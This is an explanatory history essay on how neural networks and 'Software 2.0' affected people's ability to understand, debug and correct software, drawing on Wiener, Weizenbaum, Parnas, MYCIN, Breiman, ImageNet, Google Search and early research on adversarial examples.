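# How learned software changed the debate over human control of computing

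## How people controlled programs written by hand

Human control of computing means people's ability to decide, predict, check and correct what a computing system does. For most of the history of electronic computers, that ability depended on source code, the instructions a programmer writes for the machine. From about 2012, a different way of making software spread through the industry. Engineers collected examples of the behaviour they wanted and used an automatic search to find numbers that would reproduce it. This method, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay, produced image recognition, machine translation and the chatbots of the 2020s. Nobody writes the instructions for such a system, and its makers have disagreed ever since about how well anyone needs to understand it.

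Hand-written code is a program whose instructions a person wrote. In learned software, numbers set by training determine the behaviour. The main kind is the neural network, a long formula that multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple cut-off and repeats this through several layers. Training is an automatic search for weights that score well on a chosen measure, such as the share of past cases the network gets right, and it produces a model. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. Interpretability means both the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs and the research that tries to increase it.

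### Writing, reading, testing and repairing

Joseph Weizenbaum (1976), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, described the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe that always obeys. In practice, someone wrote a specification of what the program should do with each kind of input. A programmer turned it into code, which a colleague could read and follow step by step. When an output was wrong, the programmer ran the same case again, checked the values along the way and found the line where they went wrong. The programmer then changed that line and ran tests, using inputs with known right answers, to see whether the fault was gone and whether the change had broken anything else.

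For some programs, a programmer could go beyond testing and prove, by formal logic, that the code met its specification. A proof covers every input the specification allows, not just those somebody thought to test, so some computer scientists in the 1970s hoped proofs would eventually replace much of the testing.

### One loan rule, written and learned

Suppose a bank wants a program to decide on small loans. A programmer might write a rule that approves anyone with an income of at least 30,000, debts of at most 40% of income, and no more than one missed payment in the past year.

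The bank could instead train a model on its old loans. Say the search arrives at this formula, with income in tens of thousands and debt in tenths of income:

score = 0.8 × income − 0.5 × debt − 1.2 × missed payments − 1

An applicant with a score above zero gets the loan. The table follows two applicants through both versions, and through attempts to change each.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
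|---|---|---|
| Income | 28,000 | 90,000 |
| Debt as share of income | 30% | 90% |
| Missed payments | 0 | 2 |
| Written rule | refuse | refuse |
| Written rule, income limit lowered to 28,000 | approve | refuse |
| Learned score | −0.26: refuse | −0.70: refuse |
| Learned score, income weight raised to 0.9 | 0.02: approve | 0.20: approve |
| Learned score, after one training step on A | 0.10: approve | 0.36: approve |

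The programmer can trace A's refusal to one line of the written rule, the income limit. If the bank decides that people like A are good customers, she can lower the limit to 28,000. She knows before running the program that this will affect only applicants who earn between 28,000 and 30,000 and meet the other two conditions. B is not one of them.

The learned formula is still quite readable. One missed payment lowers an applicant's score as much as 15,000 of income raises it, since the weight on a missed payment, 1.2, is one and a half times the 0.8 given to each 10,000 of income. A clerk can work out that A, with the same share of debt, would have needed an income just above 31,250. But A was refused because the total fell short, and no single line accounts for the refusal. Raising the weight on income enough to accept A would also accept B, who owes 90% of a year's income and has missed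 two payments, because the weight applies to everyone and helps high earners most.

Engineers rarely edit weights by hand and instead retrain the model. If the records show that A repaid an earlier loan, a simple training rule adds to each weight a small fraction (here 0.02) of the input it multiplies. The income weight goes from 0.8 to 0.856, the debt weight from −0.5 to −0.44 and the constant from −1 to −0.98, while the weight on missed payments does not change because A has none. A's score rises to 0.10 and B's to 0.36. If B defaulted, the next step pushes the weights back, and training continues through thousands of records until the errors stop falling. Large networks learn by gradient descent, a more general form of this procedure, which calculates the direction that reduces the error for each weight and moves the weight slightly that way. The bank directly controls the choice of records,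 the inputs and the measure of success, but it does not need to know in advance where the thresholds should be.

A formula with millions of weights loses most of what made the small one readable. A single layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 intermediate values has a million weights. Each intermediate value is a mixture of all the inputs and has no name like "income" or "debt." The next layer mixes these values again, so the effect of one weight depends on many others. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes a 1999 engineering paper's observation that developers can learn little about why a network produced a particular answer by inspecting its numbers.

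A further difficulty affects even models with far fewer than a million weights, because very different models can predict the same thing about equally well. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) considered predicting something from the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the resulting equations are almost equally accurate. He illustrated this with three equations whose errors were within 1% of one another. The first and second had no variable in common, so a reader would draw quite different conclusions from them about what matters. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. Someone who reads the weights of one such network learns about the formula that the search happened to find, which may be a poor guide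 to the thing it predicts.

The comparison favors the written rule, though, because that rule is only three lines long. MIRI's survey asks, without answering, whether a system of 100,000 explicit rules would still be easier to follow than a statistical model with 100,000 parts. Critics of computing had raised much the same doubt decades earlier.

### Programs that outran their makers

Some programs were learning numerical weights by 1960, earlier than most accounts suggest. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by Norbert Wiener, describes checkers machines developed at IBM that gave weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility. Between games, such a machine worked out which weights best matched the games it had won, then used them in later play. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics,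 the study of control and communication in animals and machines, concluded that the makers of these programs no longer had fully effective control over them.

Wiener's argument did not depend on learning, however. He granted that people can in principle eventually understand any machine they build. But a machine that acts faster than people can analyse it will have done its damage by the time their criticism is ready, so understanding has to keep pace with performance. He also thought an off switch was not enough, because the operator must know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his own limbs. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Every instruction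 in that factory could be legible, and the owner would still learn too late that he had asked for the wrong thing.

Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, quoted Wiener's passage and said that the situation it described had arrived in ordinary hand-written software. He made an exception for programs that rest on an explicit theory. A user who disputes an answer from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, is disputing a piece of mathematics and can look it up. Weizenbaum worried about systems that teams had patched together over many years, such as the target-selection programs of the Vietnam War and the Pentagon's war games. By the time these systems came into use, most of the original programmers had gone, so no person or small group understood the whole.

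He concluded that officials were making decisions by criteria that nobody knew explicitly and nobody could change, since any substantial modification was likely to bring the system down. He saw the same difficulty in the operating systems of some large computers, which no one liked and no one could replace. Responsibility was lost too, because one can argue with a text by imagining its author, and these systems in effect had no author.

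Weizenbaum repeated the point in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, as one reason for keeping computers out of legal judgments, psychotherapy and battlefield planning. A lecture slide on the book, from the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, applies it to the later chess computer Deep Blue, noting that one may know how the machine works and still not know why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. Weizenbaum gave examples but did not count the systems that people could no longer understand, so it is hard to say how common they were. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, his student Rosenberg (1980) concluded that, in practice, people who cannot comprehend a large system have to trust it.

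The philosopher Margaret Boden was more hopeful. In a 1977 passage that MIRI's survey reproduces, she compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knows enough magic to start the brooms but not enough to stop them, and asked whether some ways of writing programs would "tend to keep control in human hands". Part of her answer was that programs should be intelligible and explicit, so that their workings are not hidden in procedures whose purpose is unclear. This is good advice for a single programmer, who can design a program to be understood, but it helps less with the case Weizenbaum had described, where a program became obscure because many people had worked on it over many years.

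### The dispute over proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued against relying on formal proofs to establish confidence in programs too large for anyone to read. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to one another, find its mistakes and use the result. Proofs of programs do not get this scrutiny, they wrote, because they are tedious without being deep and run to dozens of pages even for a small program, so no one will read them for pleasure or discuss them with a colleague.

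They also objected that a person must translate informal requirements into a formal program, and no proof covers that step. This objection is hard to answer with any tool. Real specifications are also enormous (the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates) and change daily or hourly. Programs are discontinuous, meaning that changing one line can wreck a system in ways its programmers do not understand and cannot predict, so a proof of yesterday's version is worth little today.

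De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as bridge builders do, rather than perfection. They accepted that engineers must take on work they do not fully understand. For example, programmers used a numerical method called Reverse Cuthill–McKee for years because it clearly beat the ordinary version in trials, long before anyone could show why. De Millo and colleagues called such code, all of it written by hand, "black-box code".

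Some readers were relieved by the paper. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, thanked the journal for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs that his company's programs were correct. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also replied in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). In a later note, he said the paper made excellent observations, but he objected to being offered a choice between sensible engineering that ignored proof altogether and a version of proof that only the most naive enthusiasts defended, though he conceded that there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

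Lamport's side has fared better than the paper suggested it would. MIRI's survey lists flight control software, a compiler and an operating system kernel that were formally verified in part or in whole, and AI has since revived the method. But for a long time, few systems were fully verified. In IBM's CICS, a transaction-processing system often cited as a success for formal methods, engineers applied them to only about a tenth of the code.

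### What made software reliable enough to use

In June 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He had researched software engineering for more than 20 years, including over eight years on real-time programs for military aircraft. The essays he submitted with his resignation, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), contain one of the plainest accounts of how hand-written software came to work in practice.

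Parnas began with a mathematical difference between analog devices and software. In an analog device, small changes in input produce small changes in output, so an engineer who checks some cases can trust the ones between them. Software has a vast number of distinct states, and a small change in input can produce a large change in output, so passing one test gives little evidence about similar cases. Programmers mostly write by thinking through the steps in the order the computer will execute them. When several things can happen at the same time, this method produces systems "that nobody can understand completely".

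Much software works well enough, Parnas argued, because people fix it through trial and error. Companies release a program once the rate at which they find new errors falls to a level management accepts, and users learn to avoid the remaining bugs. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make repairs, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile shield could not be fixed this way, since its first realistic test would be the war itself. Proofs could not replace testing, he argued, because the ones he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and no one could write a trustworthy specification for an attack whose features the enemy would choose. Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) likewise warned that reliable software for such a system might be impossible.

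Parnas was writing about software that had to work the first time. His conclusion does not apply to a payroll program, but his description of ordinary practice still does. People kept control of large programs more by watching them fail and having time to repair them than by understanding them. A learned system can also be managed this way, up to a point, but the person repairing it will have no faulty line of code to find.

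### Expert systems that could show their rules

Artificial intelligence researchers had meanwhile built programs that could explain their own reasoning. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a list of if-then rules. The best-known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how its explanations worked. Under Rule 009, if an organism was round and a laboratory stain test on it was negative, there was strongly suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*. The designers composed all the rules from about 60 standard elements and gave each element an English template, so the program could print any rule as a sentence.

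When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program would then print its current goal, the conditions it had already established and the rule that needed the missing fact. Typing WHY again moved up to the next goal. Typing HOW listed the rules behind an earlier conclusion, or showed that the doctor had supplied the fact herself. The program could do this because it kept a record of every goal and rule during the consultation. The rule it printed was the one it had applied, rather than a plausible explanation added afterwards.

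When Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, he found that the reasons for the rules were missing, as he reported in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program didn't record this, so a student could read the rule without learning when it might be right to break it. MYCIN also couldn't explain why it considered one hypothesis before another. Often the reason was just the order in which somebody had typed in the rules. As a young researcher, Clancey had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought the label should have described them as the team's representations of what certain doctors knew.

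Parnas was harsher about the whole approach. He wrote that developers of rule-based programs add a new rule whenever they meet a case that the old ones miss, and end up with a program whose behaviour is hard to predict. He trusted such programs even less than badly structured conventional code, and cited a report that the field's showpiece, a system for configuring VAX computers, had become a "maintenance nightmare". His evidence about that system was secondhand, and he was a critic of the method, but Clancey, who supported it, had found a related weakness. Each rule could be read, but much of what governed how the rules worked together was not written down.

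### Breiman's two cultures

By 2001 statisticians were arguing over whether to choose a readable model or an accurate one. Breiman, who had worked as a consultant for 13 years before joining Berkeley's statistics department, divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the first assume that a simple process, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, produced the data, and they estimate the weights and draw conclusions from them. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and judge a method only by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman, who belonged to the second culture, guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first.

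Breiman's evidence came from decision trees, which classify a case by a series of yes-or-no questions. He gave them an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. When he showed a tree of court delays to a roomful of Colorado judges, one of them recognised a district he had long thought slow. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and takes a vote among them. The forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on a test of recognising letters, and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data. But nobody can follow 100 trees at once, and Breiman gave the forest an F for interpretability. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the reasons afterwards.

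Breiman had a better argument than the accuracy scores, which was that when a readable model fits badly, its weights describe the model and not the world. He recalled a well-known statistician who fitted a weighted sum to faculty salaries, found a significant weight on gender and announced strong evidence of discrimination, without checking that salaries followed such a formula. But Breiman's own figures show that the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies a great deal. On diabetes data the forest's error was 24.2% and the single tree's was 25.3%, a difference that many doctors would happily accept for a model they could read. His test also assumed that future cases would resemble past ones, which fails when a system is given something new.

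On one of his ten data sets, images of handwritten postal-code digits, the forest was less accurate than at least two other methods. It misread 6.2% of the digits. A support vector machine, which separates classes by the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, misread 4.1%, and a neural network that researchers had tailored to the task misread 5.1%.

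## Learned models replace hand-written components, 2012 to 2016

Photographs of ordinary objects are much harder to classify than the postal-code digits in Breiman's comparison, which come in only ten kinds. In 2012 most computer vision researchers still believed that people who understood the task had to design a program for it carefully by hand. A contest entry from the University of Toronto changed most of their minds within a year or two. By 2016 Google had put learned models into speech recognition, translation and, more hesitantly, its search engine.

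### The 2012 ImageNet contest

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the Toronto entry in the ImageNet contest. The contest supplied about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Each program then gave its five best guesses for every new photograph, and made an error if none was correct. The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up 26.2%. Part of that lead came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

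The runner-up also used machine learning, but only in its last step. Its designers applied procedures that turn a photograph into lists of summary numbers, called Fisher vectors, then trained several classifiers on those lists. In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy later described this approach as engineered features with "a bit of machine learning sprinkled on top".

The Toronto network worked directly from the pixels. It had 60 million weights in eight layers. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning that each slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and recorded how strongly each patch matched. The first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each filter had 363 numbers. Nobody chose these numbers; they began as small random values, and training adjusted them over about 90 passes through the photographs, which took five or six days on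 two graphics cards. By the end, many of the filters responded to edges at a particular angle and others to blobs of colour. Visualising what networks learn later became a research subject in itself.

Engineers therefore no longer had to write the code that picks out edges, textures and shapes, but they still made many decisions by hand. Krizhevsky and his co-authors chose the number and size of the layers, enlarged the data with shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs, and divided the learning rate by ten whenever the error stopped falling. They judged these choices mainly by results, so they could tell that a layer mattered without knowing what it contributed. For example, removing any of the middle convolutional layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on a stricter measure that allows only one guess, even though no convolutional layer held more than 1%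 of the weights.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper, was republished in 2017 with a new prologue. According to the prologue, reviewers for the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The prologue's answer was that with enough data and computing power, "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. This account comes from the side that won the dispute, and it doesn't really answer the reviewers' objection, since the 2012 network gave little insight of that kind either. But researchers who cared about accuracy had a strong reason to stop asking for it. *Deep Learning to Solve Challenging Problems*, a 2019 slide deck by the Google engineer Jeff Dean, gives the best error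 rate on image recognition as 26% in 2011 and 3% in 2016, compared with 5% for people.

### Speech and translation

In speech recognition, the learned model replaced another statistical model. Older recognisers used a hidden Markov model to represent speech as a chain of sounds, each with some probability of following the last, and Gaussian mixture models to estimate how well a slice of audio matched each sound. According to *the rise of the thinking machine*, an online history of AI, researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM showed in 2012 that replacing the mixture models with a deep neural network brought consistent and substantial improvements. The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) reported that the change made speech recognition on Android phones almost as good as human transcription. The networks were also expensive to run. Google's Jeff Dean recalled working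 out in 2012 that if 100 million users talked to their phones for three minutes a day, the company would need to double the number of computers in its data centres. Google designed its own chip for running neural networks.

Google Translate had also depended on data from the start. Dean (2026) recalled that the first version, in 2006, used a language model trained on trillions of words. Phrase-based systems like this one cut a sentence into short phrases, look up candidate translations in a table compiled from existing translations, and use the language model to choose a fluent combination. An engineer could at least look up a bad entry in the table. Google's slides for the translation workshop IWSLT (2017) describe the old system as "lots of individual pieces", which engineers had tuned more or less separately, and its replacement as a single neural network.

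Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, wrote that the neural approach avoids many brittle design choices. In human evaluations, their system cut errors by 60% when translating between English and French, Spanish or Chinese. They also listed three weaknesses that had held earlier neural translators back: slowness, trouble with rare words, and a tendency to leave some words of the original untranslated. Because of the last weakness, a user may read a fluent sentence without knowing that part of the original is missing. In September 2016 Google moved all its Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million requests a day, to the new system, as Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* announced. The team had expected the work to take three years, but it took thirteen and a half months, according to the slides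 *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*.

A popular claim is that 500 lines of code replaced 500,000 in Google Translate. The figure comes from O'Reilly's *What machine learning means for software development*, which attributes it to Dean but does not say where he gave it, so it is secondhand. The 500 lines also relied on TensorFlow, Google's large machine learning library, which somebody had to write and maintain. The figure may fairly measure how much less code the Translate team had to maintain, but it overstates how much code disappeared from the whole system.

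Competition gave companies another reason to switch. In an internal Google message quoted by Willison (2024), Eric Lehman wrote that deep learning had "reset the translation game" and more or less wiped out past advantages. A small startup still beat Google's new translator on benchmarks, and Lehman warned that an outside company might do the same in search.

### Google Search and the case for debugging

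Amit Singhal joined Google in 2000, rewrote its founders' ranking method, and ran search until February 2016. In MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves*, Danny Sullivan, who had covered search engines for nearly 20 years, described how ranking worked under Singhal. Engineers wrote code to count and weigh the links to a page, check how often and where the page used certain words, and estimate a site's authority. If a search gave poor results, an engineer could see what each signal had contributed and adjust the one at fault.

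The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?*, from February 2016, reported that Singhal had hesitated to use machine learning more widely because it might be unpredictable and opaque, but gave no source. The most specific account comes from an anonymous former engineer who worked on search from 2019 to 2023. The engineer recalled a "semi-famous" internal document in which Singhal argued, against other leaders of the search group, that Google should use less machine learning, or contain it as far as possible, so that people could understand and debug the ranking. The engineer arrived three years after Singhal left, and this recollection is weaker evidence than the document itself would be.

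Hand-written ranking was also very hard to predict, according to an engineer who worked on search in 2005 and 2006. The engineer told The Stack Overflow Podcast that it was mostly "a very sophisticated but rule-based system". The anonymous engineer also described finding an off-by-one error in an old formula that had been reordering the top results for 15% of searches since 2015. Nobody outside Google can check this story, but it illustrates what debugging offers. The error went unnoticed for years, but once somebody found it, they could fix it by correcting one formula.

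Singhal did approve one learned system, RankBrain, which Google disclosed in late 2015. Google called it the third most important signal in ranking and said it handled a "very large fraction" of new queries. Sullivan was wary of these claims because the company had given only two or three examples. In one, RankBrain apparently recognised that "What's the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain" means much the same as "top level of the food chain", so Google could fetch results for the more common search. He inferred from this that RankBrain mostly interpreted queries and did little to choose among pages. The Christian Science Monitor reported that it scored 10% higher than Google's own engineers on search evaluations. Without a description of the test, that score is weak evidence that RankBrain would have made a better search engine than the engineers' code.

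John Giannandrea, who had led Google's work on machine learning, succeeded Singhal. Neither the Monitor nor MarTech linked Singhal's retirement to the disagreement, though both took the choice of successor as a sign of where search was going. Learned models did spread, and in November 2017 *Deep Learning is Eating Software* (Warden, 2017), by the Google engineer Pete Warden, listed search ranking among the company's publicly known upgrades to deep learning. The anonymous engineer had the impression that complexity "exploded" after Singhal left, with every team launching as many deep learning projects as it could.

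The worry about debugging continued after Singhal left, however. At a public session in March 2017, a year into Giannandrea's tenure, Google's Gary Illyes said he did not expect machine learning to take over most of the ranking because it was too hard to debug (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google: Machine Learning Won't Take Over The Google Algorithm*, 2017). He had said the same in October 2016.

Nikola Todorovic, a director of engineering who has worked on search for 15 years, gave a similar explanation in May 2026 on Google's podcast, Search Off the Record. Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search* quotes him as saying that such models can "function like a kind of a black box", which makes them hard to fix or replace as the rest of search changes. Google therefore tried them early in SafeSearch, its filter for explicit results. An image classifier there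 produces one separate score, so engineers can rework it without affecting the main ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* (2026) also reported that Google isolates learned systems to give engineers a better chance of finding out why something went wrong.

Todorovic also said that AI Overviews, the written summaries Google shows with its results, rely on retrieval and ranking of "the old style, the old school". That ranking must still include learned models. In an interview with ML@Scale's *One deleted model with one over-trusted agent*, Francesco Lorenzo, a Google engineer, described a model that estimates web page quality and feeds directly into ranking.

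The evidence for Singhal's personal role is an unsourced news report and one recollection. The evidence about Google's practice is better. Illyes and Todorovic, speaking publicly nine years apart, both said Google limited where it used learned models because they were hard to debug. Concern about understanding the models did influence engineering, but it led Google to restrict their use more than to examine how they worked.

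### Changing anything changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, ten Google engineers explained why a learned model is hard to keep separate from everything around it (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They borrowed the idea of technical debt, the later cost of work that a team does quickly now, and argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and some new ones. They wrote from experience and measured very little, so the paper is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they occur.

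They called one problem entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a search company trains a model to predict how useful people will find a page, using the number of links to it and the number of clicks it gets. Put both inputs on a scale where the average page scores 0 and a typical deviation is 1. Each input has a correlation of 0.6 with usefulness (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Popular pages tend to get both links and clicks, so the two inputs also have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Training that minimises the squared error then gives this weight:

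weight on links = (links' correlation with usefulness − 0.8 × clicks' correlation with usefulness) ÷ (1 − 0.8²)

The weight on links is (0.6 − 0.48) ÷ 0.36, or 0.33, and clicks get the same weight by symmetry. Suppose a team then removes spam from the link data, which raises the links' correlation with usefulness to 0.7 and changes nothing else. After retraining, the weight on links rises to (0.7 − 0.48) ÷ 0.36, or 0.61, and the weight on clicks falls to (0.6 − 0.56) ÷ 0.36, or 0.11. The table also includes two other changes to the original model: removing links, and adding reading time as a third input with the same correlations as the others.

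| | Weight on links | Weight on clicks | Weight on reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.33 | 0.33 | none |
| Cleaner link data | 0.61 | 0.11 | none |
| Links removed | none | 0.60 | none |
| Reading time added | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The weight on clicks is different in every row, although the click data never changed. Because the inputs overlap, training divides the weight among them, and changing one input changes the weights on the others. This can reverse the ranking of two pages, even if neither had any spam links to remove. Page P has a click score of 2 and average links, and page Q has a link score of 1 and average clicks. The original model gives P 0.67 and Q 0.33, but after the spam is removed, P gets 0.22 and Q gets 0.61.

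A programmer who had set both weights to 0.33 by hand could have installed the cleaner data without changing them. P would have stayed ahead of Q, and the formula would have explained about 47% of the variation in usefulness instead of 49%. That is a small loss in exchange for stability, but a company with billions of searches may well prefer the extra two percentage points.

Sculley and colleagues suggested training separate models and combining their predictions, which is close to what Google did with SafeSearch. But they warned that improving one model can make the combined predictions less accurate. Combining models often works well because they make different mistakes, and this benefit can shrink if the improved model's remaining mistakes coincide more often with the others'.

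Undocumented dependencies cause other problems. A compiler can list which parts of a program use a given function, but in 2015 few teams had a similar tool for data. One team might save a model's predictions to a log file, and another might start using the file as an input without telling anyone. When the first team improves its model, the second team's system changes too, perhaps for the worse. Even correcting an error can do damage. If an input has always read too high, the model will have learned to compensate, and it will keep compensating after someone corrects the input without notice. Sculley and colleagues also imagined a shop that keeps both old and new product numbers as inputs. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model makes errors on the products for which it still relied on them.

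Feedback loops make it even harder to predict what a model will do. A model that chooses which results people see also influences which results they click, and those clicks may become its next training data. A loop can also form between systems that have no direct connection. If one model picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, improving the first changes what people click, and the second adjusts to those clicks. Two investment firms' trading models can affect each other in the same way through the market.

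Entanglement makes the trial-and-error repair that Parnas had described less effective, because a repair in one place can cause a failure somewhere else. Sculley and colleagues recommended watching the live system more closely. For instance, a team could check that the share of emails a filter marks as spam matches the share that turn out to be spam, and could limit automatic actions and alert a person when the system reaches a limit. They did not treat hand-written code as safe either. In their most dramatic example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code that nobody had removed.

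### Errors without a faulty line

In all of these cases, an engineer with enough time could hope to find the log file or changed input that caused the trouble. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported a failure with no such cause to find. They changed the pixels in photographs that the 2012 Toronto network had classified correctly, so slightly that a person could hardly see any difference. The network then labelled the photographs as ostriches. Sutskever, who had helped build the network, was a co-author.

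They called such images adversarial examples. The search that produced them was much like training, except that it held the weights fixed and adjusted the pixels to make a chosen wrong label more likely. They looked for the smallest change that produced the wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Over 64 images, the average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied.

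Random changes to an image cause almost no errors, even when they are as large as changes tailored to fool the network. On handwritten digits, random noise with a typical size of 0.1 caused no errors in a small network with two hidden layers, while tailored changes averaging 0.058 made it misread every digit in its training set. This is why ordinary testing had not revealed the weakness. The network could have a test error of 1.64% and still misread a slightly altered version of every digit it got right.

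A simpler formula helps to explain the difference. It takes about 150,000 pixel values, the number in the Toronto network's input, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results to get a score. If someone moves every pixel by 0.005 in whichever direction raises the score, each pixel adds only 0.00005, but together they add about 7.5. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02. A programmer could check each step of the calculation, as with hand-written code, and would find every multiplication correct. No single weight causes the large change, so changing one would make almost no difference.

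*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers, which score an image with a weighted sum, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, though many people took these for a flaw of deep networks in particular. Szegedy and colleagues had already included three linear classifiers in their tests. The weakness therefore does not come simply from having too many layers to follow, since a model whose formula fits on one line can have it.

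Images designed to fool one network could also fool others. In a test on digit recognition, images designed to fool one network also fooled a somewhat smaller one 20.3% of the time, although the smaller network had made no errors on the original digits. Images designed for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues also found that many adversarial examples worked on networks trained on an entirely separate set of digit images. An attacker might therefore be able to fool a network without having access to it.

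These neural networks could give different labels to two nearly identical images, even when they classified one of them correctly. Vision researchers had generally assumed that such images would get the same label. Because a neural network is made of smooth arithmetic, it might also have seemed safe from the abrupt jumps that Parnas had warned of in software.

Szegedy and colleagues had no line of code to correct, so they changed the training data. They mixed in adversarial examples from a pool, part of which they continually replaced, while training a small network to recognise digits. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with a standard method and about 1.3% for the best alternative. The network was more accurate, but this did not show that it could resist new attacks. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial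 Examples* reported that no model had yet resisted adversarial examples while matching the best accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers have since proposed many attacks, defences and explanations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) added to the explanations more than 12 years after the first report.

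## The Software 2.0 argument of 2017 and its critics

Szegedy and colleagues had made their digit network more accurate by changing its training data. In 2017 several people in the industry began to describe this kind of work as a new form of programming.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, gave an early version of the idea in a lecture that April. In *Creating Software with Machine Learning* (2017), he said that people used to write down every step of a task but could now supply examples, and "the computer is going to write the programs for us". One of his examples was a program that decides whether "bank" means a riverbank or a money bank. It starts with a bag of words from each dictionary definition. For each new sentence, it works out which bag the words more probably came from, then adds them to that bag. It contains no grammar and no facts about banks. Four versions of the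 method got 80 to 85% of cases right after a million words of text, and accuracy levelled off at perhaps 95 to 97% as the text approached a billion words. The extra text improved accuracy far more than the choice of version did.

A person can read those word counts, but Norvig was less comfortable with larger learned systems. In ordinary code, he said, a programmer can find a bug by looking for the module that turns good data into bad. In a learned system "everything affects everything", so there is no such module. Engineers also could not get an explanation of its behavior from the system, though two months later he questioned how useful such explanations would be.

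### A program found by search

On 11 November 2017 Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, published *Software 2.0*. He thought neural networks were the start of a change in how people make software, and that it was wrong to treat them as one more tool for classifying data.

His argument begins with the set of all possible programs, which he called program space. A programmer who writes code line by line picks one point in that space. An engineer who builds a neural network chooses a goal and an architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers). The architecture defines a region of that space, and training searches the region for a program that meets the goal.

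The bank's loan formula, for example, has three weights and a constant, so each version of it is a point in a four-dimensional space. The training step on applicant A moved the formula a short distance through that space. The search can take steps like this because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the score, which shows the direction of improvement. However, whoever chooses the architecture excludes most programs before the search begins. In this case, the search cannot reach the bank's written rule, because a single weighted sum cannot reproduce three separate limits.

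Karpathy compared training a neural network to compiling a program. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. In *Software 2.0* the dataset and the architecture are the source code, training is the compilation, and the finished network is the binary. Because architectures and training methods were becoming standard, most of the remaining work was collecting, cleaning and labelling data. Karpathy expected teams to split into "2.0 programmers", who edit the datasets, and a few "1.0 programmers", who maintain the training code and tools. He thought the method would spread wherever people could easily test a behaviour many times but had trouble writing out the steps to produce it.

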